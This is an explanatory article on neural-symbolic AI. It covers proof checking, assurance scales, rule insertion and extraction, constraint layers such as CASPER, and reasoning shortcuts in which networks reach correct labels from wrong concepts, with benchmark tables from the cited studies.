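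Even a complete check can't show whether a proof credits earlier work or whether the theorem matters. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs that left no step unproved. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever thought of it first. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field, and only seven seemed relevant to him, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

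Proof checking is still very useful because it reduces what people have to read. To trust that a theorem is true, a mathematician only has to check that its formal statement and definitions match the intended ones, and can leave the proof to the computer. Bastounis and colleagues mention a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem by the AI company Anthropic that took 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Checking a statement is harder when it depends on many specialised definitions, and harder still outside mathematics, where people may not agree on what the correct formula would be.

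### Guarantees for the whole system

Chiatti and 16 colleagues, including d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, see a general problem in systems of this kind. Companies typically assemble AI systems from modules that they design and optimise separately. This speeds up development, but the resulting "non-compositional" pipeline has no formal guarantees on its overall behaviour. Errors pass from one module to the next, and behaviour can change abruptly where two modules meet.

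Even with a perfect solver, small translation errors accumulate. If a language model translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, about 40% of ten-sentence problems will reach the solver with at least one error.

The guarantee is missing because we have only test results for the network, not because the logic is in a separate module. If we knew that the network reads at least 95% of chess boards correctly, and deduction is exact, we would know that the whole system answers at least 95% of them correctly.

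Chiatti and colleagues propose to describe AI systems by four properties, whose initials spell RAIL: reasoning, assurances, interfacing (the representations that people and modules use to exchange information) and learning. Each property has a scale with five positions. The scale for assurances concerns how well a system can guarantee a stated requirement, such as never entering an unsafe state:

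| Position | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requires external validation | Training takes no account of the requirement, so someone has to test the result | A network trained only on data |
| Relaxed constraints | Training penalizes violations but does not exclude them | A fuzzy rule in the loss |
| Mixed constraint handling | The system combines penalties with strict limits | A network with a layer that gives forbidden outputs probability 0 |
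| Verified ex-post | A check follows training or comes after each output | A program that removes predicted facts that contradict known ones |
| Verified by design | The structure of the system rules out violations | A network whose architecture guarantees that rotating the input has the right effect |

The scale shows that "neural-symbolic" covers systems with very different guarantees, but a system's position on it is meaningful only relative to a particular requirement. Chiatti and colleagues credit AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, with strong assurances by design. They are right about the validity of the proof, but AlphaProof's use of Lean gives no assurance that the formal theorem expresses what a person asked. They make a similar point about networks with built-in physical laws, whose assurances depend on the designer having assumed the right laws.

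Their advice to industry is also open to question. They acknowledge that existing software stacks work well enough to deploy, but suggest replacing the handwritten code between modules with differentiable components, for example by turning a pre-processing script into a penalty in the loss. This would let the modules learn together, but the system could rank lower on the assurance scale, because a penalty only makes violations less likely, while a script that filters out every forbidden case enforces the rule each time it runs. Chiatti and colleagues describe their treatment as purely qualitative and say that practical use will require formal definitions and concrete metrics.

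## What is left of the logic after training

CILP's correctness theorem holds only while the weights stay within its bounds, and training minimises a loss that does not include those bounds. In the earlier example, the weights had to be at least 6.93 and the designer chose 7, so the theorem no longer applies if training lowers one weight by slightly more than 1%. The network may still compute the right logic, because the bound is set for the worst case, but there is no longer a proof that it does.

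### How training changes a rule

Larger changes can alter the rule itself. Take a KBANN unit for B ← C ∧ ¬D ∧ E, with a weight of 4 for C and E, a weight of −4 for D, and a bias of 6. It switches on in only one of the eight possible cases, when C and E are true and D is false. Suppose training changes the weights to 4.2 for C, 4.1 for E and −3.9 for D, and lowers the bias to 2.1. The unit now switches on in four cases, including one that the original rule excluded, where C, D and E are all true and the total is 4.4.

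Such a change may be an improvement, because KBANN's designers expected the experts' rules to contain mistakes. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted both modified versions of the original rules and rules describing new features that the trained KBANN networks had constructed. Until someone extracts these rules, there is no written version of the program that the trained network follows. A designer could keep the original rules intact by freezing the weights, as in the modal networks, but training could then no longer correct the experts' mistakes.

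*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) calls this way of inserting knowledge "strong encoding" and warns that the knowledge may vanish over time. It contrasts this with soft encoding, in which the network learns the knowledge, for example from a penalty in the loss.

### How often penalties fail

A network trained with a penalty has to learn both to recognise the data and to satisfy the theory, and it may learn the second only partly. Semantic loss, for instance, is the negative logarithm of the probability that an output sampled from the network satisfies the rule, so a loss of 0.1 leaves a probability of nearly 10% that the output breaks it. A low loss on the training examples also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones.

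Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, measured how often networks obey their rules on new inputs. They used three tasks:

- find the shortest path between two points in a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its connections missing;
- predict how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others;
- find the cheapest route across a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II.

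An output is valid if it is a connected path or a proper ranking, and correct if it matches the right answer exactly. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Path: valid | Path: correct | Sushi: valid | Sushi: correct | Warcraft: valid | Warcraft: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| Semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 | 69.8 | 15.0 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Semantic loss with entropy term | 91.6 | 30.1 | 96.0 | 18.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
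| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 |

Semantic loss helps a great deal on the two small tasks, but about a quarter of the paths and 30% of the rankings are still invalid. The entropy term reduces violations further by discouraging the network from spreading its probability over many valid outputs. This is the opposite of what the "spreading" loss does, which van Krieken and colleagues used to counter overconfidence.

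On the Warcraft maps, semantic loss raises the share of valid routes by only about four percentage points. The network without the rule already labels 97.7% of the squares correctly, but that still leaves about three mistakes on each 144-square map, and a single wrong square can break a route.

### Layers that exclude violations

The semantic probabilistic layer in the last row of the table replaces the network's final layer. It assigns a probability of exactly zero to every output that breaks the rule:

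p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the distribution that the network would otherwise give for input x. The factor c is 1 if the output y satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Ahmed and colleagues give the example of labelling pictures under the rules that every cat is an animal and every dog is an animal. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, "dog" 0.1 and "animal" 0.4, and treats the three as independent. If every label above 0.5 counts as true, the picture is labelled "cat" but not "animal", which breaks the first rule. The combinations that break a rule have a total probability of 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.492. The layer removes them and divides the probability of each remaining combination by their total, 0.508. The most probable answer is then "cat and animal, but not dog", at 0.288/0.508, or about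 0.57.

This guarantee survives training because the weights can change q but not c. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* makes a similar point about the ordinary softmax layer, which converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Every network with such a layer encodes the knowledge that the classes are alternatives, whatever else it has learned.

The semantic probabilistic layer must compile the rule into a circuit, which can become very large. Ahmed and colleagues give a size of 10¹⁰ for the Warcraft circuit. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) proposes a layer that avoids computing a distribution over all valid outputs. It goes through the output variables in an order chosen by the user and works out which values the rule allows for each, given the choices already made. If the network's most probable value is allowed, the layer keeps it. Otherwise,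 it takes the most probable allowed value and adjusts the probabilities just enough to make that value the most probable overall. For example, if a shape must be yellow but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2, the layer changes these probabilities to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2.

Before training, a compilation step derives additional rules so that an early choice can't leave a later variable without an allowed value. The output is therefore always valid, but it may depend on the order in which the variables are set. In the cat example, starting with "cat" makes "cat" true, which forces "animal" to be true. Starting with "animal" makes "animal" false, which forces "cat" and "dog" to be false. The second answer is valid but has a probability of only 0.21 under the semantic probabilistic layer.

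### Where the logic resides

Konathala and colleagues also used Warcraft maps, including larger ones with 900 squares. They tested using the layer only during training or only afterwards. An optimal route has the lowest possible cost. A method timed out if it needed more than five seconds per training example.

| Method | 12 × 12: valid (%) | 12 × 12: optimal (%) | 30 × 30: valid (%) | 30 × 30: optimal (%) |
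|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CTSketch (approximate) | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSoftLog (approximate) | 68.3 | 65.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| CCN+ (guaranteed) | 100 | 74.2 | Timed out | Timed out |
| CASPER | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| CASPER, added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

The last two rows are the most informative about training. When the layer was removed after training, the network produced about as many valid routes as a network that had never had the rule. Adding the layer to an already trained network gave almost the full benefit. In this experiment, the semantics governed the system's answers through the layer but had hardly any effect on what the network's weights learned.

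The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on both map sizes. Ahmed and colleagues had already used it on maps of the smaller size and got 78.2% of routes exactly right, so the timeouts don't rule out using it on those maps. Konathala and colleagues wrote the path rule in a different, step-by-step form and set a strict time limit.

The computation needed for CASPER's compilation can also grow exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of earlier variables that the rules connect to a single variable. Addition is a favourable case. CASPER took 240 seconds for one pass through the training data for sums of 1,024 digits, almost exactly as long as CTSketch, which has no guarantee. The semantic probabilistic layer was already too slow at 16 digits.

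A valid output can still be wrong, because the rules in these tasks restrict only how the outputs fit together. For example, "no cat, no dog, no animal" is a valid description of any picture, including a picture of a cat. On the large maps, every route from CASPER was valid, but only about one in eight was optimal. For sums of two 100-digit numbers, CASPER was right 13.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for DeepSoftLog, which uses a hand-designed method for carrying digits. On eight data sets about gene function, the labels from Ahmed and colleagues' layer always respected the hierarchy of categories, but the full set was correct for only 2% to 8% of examples.

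### Four criteria for extracted rules

If training changes the rules inside a network, someone has to extract them before people can read them. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare inserting rules to compiling a program and extracting them to decompiling it. The 2019 survey by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues names four criteria for judging extracted rules, which it takes from a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle:

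- **Accuracy:** how often the rules give the right answer on new examples.
- **Fidelity:** how often the rules give the same answer as the network.
- **Consistency:** whether rules from different training runs classify new examples the same way.
- **Comprehensibility:** how easy the rules are to understand, which researchers often estimate from the number of rules and conditions.

Accuracy and fidelity can differ considerably. A network and a set of rules that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on as many as 20% of examples if they make their mistakes on different ones. The rules would be useful for making predictions but would describe the network poorly.

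### Reading a rule from one unit

The trained KBANN unit for B shows how extraction works. Its weights are 4.2 for C, 4.1 for E and −3.9 for D, and its bias is 2.1. We can treat "not D" as a condition with a weight of +3.9 if we also raise the bias by 3.9, to 6. One true condition now contributes at most 4.2, which is too little to switch the unit on. Any two contribute at least 8, which is enough. The unit therefore represents this rule:

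B ← at least 2 of {C, ¬D, E}

Researchers call this an M-of-N rule. It matches the unit in all eight cases and replaces three ordinary rules, one for each pair of conditions. The form suits neural networks because a unit also adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used rules of this form to interpret trained KBANN networks. They report that the rules closely reproduced the networks' accuracy and were better than those produced by methods that revise symbolic rules directly. They also call the rules "human comprehensible", though studies with readers would be needed to test whether people understand them.

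Another approach ignores the network's weights. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries the network and builds a decision tree that approximates its answers. They report high fidelity, but such a tree describes only what the network does and doesn't explain what its hidden units contribute.

### Sound extraction

In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) proved that their extraction method is sound, meaning that every rule it extracts is true of the network. The rules can include negated conditions, so the method can recover nonmonotonic rules like those in CILP.

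The method uses an ordering of the possible inputs to shorten the search. For the unit above, meeting an additional condition can only raise the total. If C and ¬D switch the unit on, then C, ¬D and E must do so too, so the method does not need to test that case. If C alone does not switch the unit on, meeting none of the conditions will not either. In a larger network, this ordering can fail because the same input may raise an output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. In that case, the method extracts rules from smaller parts of the network, where the ordering holds, and combines them.

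In tests on standard examples and real applications, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay found that the rules could achieve very high fidelity. But a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible states, or about 10²³⁶, and an ordering that removes most of them may still leave far too many. According to the 2019 survey, such combinatorial methods "do not scale well" to current networks, and researchers gradually paid less attention to extraction as a result. The survey also reports that extraction worked well on the first layer of a deep network but lost accuracy in higher layers. A year later, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb wrote that sound extraction normally has exponential complexity, so in practice a measure of fidelity may be all that is available.

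### Rule size and error in deeper networks

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how much fidelity shorter rules give up. They looked for an M-of-N rule for each hidden unit that minimises

L = E + βC

Here E is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, C measures the rule's complexity, and β is the weight given to complexity. C depends on how many conditions the M-of-N rule would have if written as a list of ordinary rules. For example, "at least 2 of 3" becomes three rules with two conditions each, or six conditions in total. C is the logarithm of this count divided by the logarithm of the largest count possible for a unit with the same number of inputs.

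Hidden units in these networks have continuous activations, so the method first chooses a cut-off above which each unit counts as true. It then ranks a unit's inputs by the size of their weights and tests only rules that use the highest-ranked ones. With n inputs, it tests about n² rules instead of exponentially many, but it can miss the best rule if the inputs are correlated.

One unit in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing shows the trade-off:

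| Rule | Conditions when written out | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 2.5 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 12 | 4.3 |
| A single condition | 1 | 13 |

(The published text gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its accuracy figures elsewhere suggest that these are fractions with a misplaced percent sign.)

The main tests used small networks for handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. In the networks trained directly on labels, only the output layer had rules that were both simple and accurate, with an average complexity of 0.087 and an error of about 1.3%. The third layer was the hardest to describe, even with longer rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many of its inputs are too weak to appear in a rule individually but have a considerable effect together.

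How well rules can describe a network also depends on how it is built and trained. Networks with the tanh activation function, which levels off at both ends, had simpler rules in their first three layers than networks with ReLU, which has no upper limit. A third network learned its first three layers as an autoencoder, by reconstructing images without labels. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe, but no rules of any length described its output layer accurately. The study's abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the networks with a highly explainable output layer.

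For the output layers of three networks trained on labels, even a small penalty on complexity made the rules much shorter:

| Data | Complexity, no penalty | Fidelity, no penalty (%) | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Fidelity, β = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100 | 0.024 | 99.9 |
| Digits | 0.7 | 99.6 | 0.06 | 98.7 |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3 | 0.06 | 98.8 |

The complexity measure is logarithmic, so the difference for digits looks smaller than it is. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to more than 10²⁷ written-out conditions, and 0.06 to about 220, roughly the size of an "at least 3 of 9" rule. The extra conditions raise fidelity by less than one percentage point.

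These figures are favourable to extraction because Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each rule the network's own activations as inputs, so errors in one layer could not affect the next. A chain of rules from the pixels to the answer would accumulate errors. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic, but can explain parts of a network.

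The search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed better rules. On two small networks, CORELS, a program that finds optimal rules within set limits, did up to about three percentage points better at similar complexity. But CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units for promoter recognition, one of KBANN's original problems. The faster, non-exhaustive search took 700 seconds on that network and reached 89% fidelity.

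One of their preliminary results shows how fidelity and accuracy can conflict. They altered 1,000 images of digits so that the network misclassified all of them, then replaced its output layer with the most complex extracted rules. The rules classified 376 of the images correctly, so they may be a better classifier for such images, but on those 376 their output differed from that of the network they were supposed to describe.

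### Explaining parts of a large network

For large networks, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that it may be necessary to explain individual decisions instead of the whole system, but they warn that LIME, a popular method for doing this, can have very low fidelity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest combining rules for the output layer with methods that show which parts of an image affect the relevant hidden units.

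The second step is essential. A rule such as "the answer is 3 if at least two of units 12, 40 and 77 are active" is short and may have high fidelity, but it explains little until someone finds out what those units respond to.

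## Whether learned symbols mean what their names say

In many neural-symbolic systems, the designer gives the network's outputs names such as "3" or "pedestrian" before training, and the logical rules use the same names. The names have no effect on training. If the labels give only the final answer, a network can learn to output "red light" for pictures of pedestrians, as long as the rules still lead to the right answer. Researchers usually call the named outputs concepts, and they call it a reasoning shortcut when a network produces correct labels from wrong concepts.

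### Two readings that fit every example

Suppose each example has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is their exclusive-or: 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. One network reads the images separately. It can assign the two symbols to the two digits in four ways, which lead to these answers:

| How the network reads the digits | 0 and 0 (label 0) | 0 and 1 (label 1) | 1 and 1 (label 0) |
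|---|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, and 1 as 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 as 1, and 1 as 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both as 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both as 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two readings fail when the digits differ, but the first two are always right, so we can't tell from a perfect score which of those two the network has learned. More examples wouldn't help, because the table already covers every case. In the experiment by van Krieken and colleagues described earlier, 11 of 20 networks learned the swapped reading.

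With addition, the same images determine the meaning. Two zeros add up to 0, but the swapped reading gives 2. This works for all ten digits, because two images of a digit d add up to 2d, and no other digit doubles to that sum. But if the training set contains only pairs of one 0 and one 1, every label is 1 and the swapped reading fits again.

A network that receives both images at once can learn even more shortcuts. For exclusive-or, it could output "0 and 0" whenever the digits match and "0 and 1" whenever they differ, without identifying either digit. There are 256 ways to map the four possible pairs of digits to four pairs of symbols. Sixteen of them always give the right label, of which one is the correct mapping and 15 are shortcuts.

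### How to count shortcuts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of counting into a general theory. They define a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true distribution. Better optimisation therefore can't remove it.

Their theorem assumes that each input shows its true concepts unambiguously and that these concepts determine the label. Let g be the true concepts of an input, and let β be the function that applies the rules to them. A map α gives the concepts that the network reports for each g. The number of maps that fit the data is

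Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}, summed over all maps α that the network can learn

The total is the number of maps that lead to the right label for every combination of concepts in the data. One of these is the correct map, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the total. A designer can lower the total by adding rules, covering more combinations of concepts, restricting the network's architecture, or adding a loss term that excludes some of the maps.

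In an overview of the subject, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with only two training pairs: 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and 3 and 2, with the sum 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so the network can read the four digits in 60 ways that fit. Additional information reduces this number:

| Information in the training data | Readings that fit |
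|---|---|
| The sum of each pair | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| The sum and the product | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| The sum, the product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Only sums, but also for the pairs "5 and 5" and "5 and 3" | 1 |

In the last row, the sum of 10 for two fives fixes the meaning of 5. This fixes 4 and 3, and 3 then fixes 2. The overview states that the sum and product together rule out every shortcut. This is wrong for these two pairs, because reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product.

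Architecture can make just as large a difference. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and networks with semantic loss on data that covered every combination of concepts. The tasks were adding digits and deciding whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. Between 83% and 100% of the networks that fitted the labels learned a shortcut when they could learn any map, but none did when they had to process each digit or bit separately.

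The result for three bits is consistent with the exclusive-or example, because swapping 0 and 1 preserves the label only when the number of images is even. If one network reads all three bits and swaps 0 and 1, it turns three zeros into three ones, which changes the label.

### What the theory guarantees

The theorem counts only maps that assign definite concepts to each input. A network can also spread probability over several readings, for example by giving the correct and the swapped reading 0.5 each. The overview presents a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues that covers such cases. Under this theorem, if no definite shortcut exists, any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes that mixing two readings with different labels always makes the system's answer less certain. DeepProbLog meets this condition, but some fuzzy systems may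 not.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data. For limited data, the overview cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues about systems in which a single network reads k images separately. The result applies if repeating a concept k times gives a different label for each concept, which is true of addition but not of exclusive-or on two images. A number of examples that grows roughly as 1/εᵏ is then enough to keep the share of misread concepts below ε. Halving ε therefore multiplies this number by about four with two images and about 16 with four.

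*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. It proves that checking whether any two concepts can be exchanged without changing the labels is not enough to rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut may involve a longer cycle of concepts. Suppose a network is given images of the players' hands in rock, paper, scissors, and the label is the winner. Exchanging rock and paper gives wrong winners, but a network that reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock gets every winner right.

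Designers can check for shortcuts before training. The 2026 work provides a procedure that determines whether the rules and data allow only the intended reading. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) offers a tool called countrss that estimates how many shortcuts exist. The tool translates the question into a propositional formula and counts the formula's models, using an approximate counter because exact counting is usually too slow. It assumes that the network processes separate objects separately.

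### Right labels from wrong concepts

Most tests of neural-symbolic systems report only whether the final labels are right. To measure the learned concepts as well, researchers need data in which people have labelled those concepts. The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, supplies such data for arithmetic, logical puzzles and driving. Its generators can also produce test examples with combinations that never occur in training, where shortcuts are most harmful. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that learning good concepts is "a far-from-solved problem" for both neural-symbolic and purely neural systems.

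The MNIST Even-Odd task uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The network can then read even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right, since 4 and 8, for example, have the same sum as 5 and 7. In the 2023 experiments, the F1 scores for labels, out of 100, were 85.1 for DeepProbLog, 98.1 for Logic Tensor Networks and 99.3 for semantic loss, but none of the three had an F1 score for concepts above 0.3. The networks read each digit separately, so doing this is not enough to prevent such misreadings when the data leave out most combinations.

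Marconato and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. The system must predict which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules connect these actions to 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. The "equal-use term" in the table is an addition to the loss that rewards a network for using all the concepts about equally often.

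| System and training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with the equal-use term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Network trained on concept labels only, with DeepProbLog's rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Training DeepProbLog without concept labels improved its action predictions but made its concept predictions much worse. For some actions, it reported the same set of concepts for every scene in the training data.

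Shortcuts don't explain all the errors. Even a network trained directly on the concepts scored only 60.3, because the scenes are difficult and some annotations are poor. The gap of about 21 points between this network and DeepProbLog is a better measure of the harm from learning without concept labels.

CBM-AUC is a concept-based model, a network that predicts named concepts and combines them in a simple learned layer instead of using logical rules. It has the best concept score in the table and nearly matches DeepProbLog on the actions. But it also learns unnamed concepts, and its predictions depend partly on those.

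### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent shortcuts or limit their effects. The most important differ considerably in what they remove and what they cost:

| Remedy | Shortcuts it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | All, if the labels cover every combination | People have to label the concepts |
| Several tasks at once | Those that give a wrong label in any task | Rules and labels for every task |
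| Reconstruction | Those that merge different concepts | A second network that redraws the input |
| Prototypes | Potentially as many as full concept labels | At least one labelled example of each concept |
| BEARS | None, but it makes the network less certain of affected concepts | Training several networks |

Concept labels address the problem most directly, but even twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. A flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misread the others. Networks that process objects separately need fewer labels, because what they learn about an object carries over to new combinations.

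Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the input from the concepts. If the first network labels both 2 and 5 as "4", the second can't determine which digit to draw. But if the first network only swaps the labels of two digits, the second can learn the same swap and still redraw the input correctly. Reconstruction is also difficult for complex scenes, because redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background.

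The 2023 experiments on MNIST Even-Odd tested several remedies, alone and in combination. The table gives the F1 scores for concepts:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal-use term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and equal-use term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

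No remedy worked well alone, and some reduced label accuracy. Reconstruction, for instance, lowered the label score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3. Combining remedies worked much better for two of the systems, but with semantic loss the concepts stayed poor, probably because a separate neural layer predicts the labels and can compensate for wrong concepts.

Training on several tasks was more successful. In another experiment with digits, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0 when it learned only to add, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply, and 99.8 when it learned both together. A suitable second task is hard to find outside arithmetic.

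Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use prototypes to reduce the number of labels needed. Their network converts each image into a list of numbers and assigns the concept whose labelled examples have the most similar numbers. They report that, with one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST Even-Odd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a puzzle about coloured shapes. The method depends on images of the same concept forming a distinct cluster, which is more likely for digits and simple shapes than for street scenes.

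The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten strategies for preventing shortcuts. Researchers had tested four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, on BDD-OIA, and none removed all the shortcuts.

### Making the network uncertain

As the exclusive-or experiment showed, networks that treat concepts as independent can become confident in one reading even when the data fit another equally well. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving equal probability to all readings the data can't distinguish.

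Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, approach this ideal by training several networks and rewarding them for learning different concepts. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights, and another might do the reverse. Both correctly predict "stop", so their average does too, but the average is uncertain about which concept is present. All the networks have to recognise green lights correctly, so the average remains confident about those. According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

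BEARS is useful in practice mainly because it shows which concepts need labels, so people can label the most uncertain ones first. It doesn't correct the concepts itself. In the comparison with diffusion models, it made DeepProbLog much less overconfident on MNIST Half but hardly any better at reading the digits.

### Learned rules and foundation models

Shortcuts become more common when a system also has to learn its rules, as concept-based models do. The overview gives the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd, from training data in which an even digit never comes before an odd one. A model could read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, and then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1 instead of 1.

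Here both the concepts and the rule are wrong. Concept labels help less when the rules are learned than when they are fixed, because a model can learn accurate concepts and still combine them with the wrong rule.

Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, might provide concepts without human labelling. A model trained on huge numbers of captioned images should learn to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, since their captions differ. But the overview cites 2025 studies by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues in which such models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts, so labels from these models can introduce new errors.

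Stein and colleagues found a related problem in 2025 when they asked language models to extract symbols from an input and write a program that uses them. The programs often gave the right answer even though the symbols described the input poorly. The overview compares this to a reasoning shortcut, but the cause differs because no fixed set of rules makes the wrong symbols fit. All three studies are at least several months old, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

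### Valid explanations of the wrong thing

Suppose a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian and explains, "There is a red light. If there is a red light or a pedestrian, the car must stop. Therefore the car must stop." The derivation is valid and the car's action is correct, but there is no red light. Soundness guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and here the network supplied a false premise. Extracting rules from the network wouldn't reveal the mistake, because rules with perfect fidelity would reproduce it.

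The shortcut may do no harm if people need only correct actions and neither the rules nor the kinds of scenes change. It becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, this rule allows the ambulance to drive on when people are in the road.

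Formal verification has the same weakness. A program might prove that a car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true, but this gives little assurance that the car will stop for real pedestrians if the network doesn't apply that concept to them.

Defenders of neural-symbolic systems can reply that people can at least test and correct a named concept. A developer who suspects that "red light" also responds to pedestrians can check that output on pictures of pedestrians without red lights. In an ordinary network, the developer would first have to find where, if anywhere, the network represents red lights. Methods for this exist, and rsbench uses one, but they are less direct.

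If a network has swapped two concepts, exchanging their names corrects the mistake without retraining. But if it has merged them, renaming cannot separate them, and the network has to learn the difference from new data.

Developers who have no concept labels can train several networks and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks predict the task labels equally well but disagree about the concepts, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

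These tests take extra work, and developers who see good label scores have no reason to suspect that the tests are needed. Correcting the concepts can even make a system look worse. On BDD-OIA, using concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points but lowered its action score by about three.

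## Whether people understand logical explanations

The 2019 argument starts from the premise that a logical structure makes a network comprehensible. Researchers who extract rules usually estimate comprehensibility by counting rules and conditions. A computer can do this without a reader, so the counts don't test whether people understand the rules. In 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb wrote that the field needed "comprehensibility tests", but few researchers have carried them out.

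### What the reviews found

Hamilton and colleagues examined 59 studies that apply neural-symbolic methods to language and checked whether each met five goals, including interpretability. They counted a goal as met if the study's own authors reported meeting it. Even so, only 20 of the 59 studies (34%) met the interpretability goal, and 12 met none of the five. Some authors may never have aimed for interpretability. But among the studies that apply explicit rules or logic, only 48% mention interpretability as a feature, so even designers who use logic do not always call their systems interpretable.

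Authors who claim that a system is explainable sometimes infer this from its form. Bianchi and colleagues, whom the review quotes, credit Logic Tensor Networks with "high explainability due to the fact that they ground first-order logic". Their reason concerns the notation and leaves open what a reader would understand from it.

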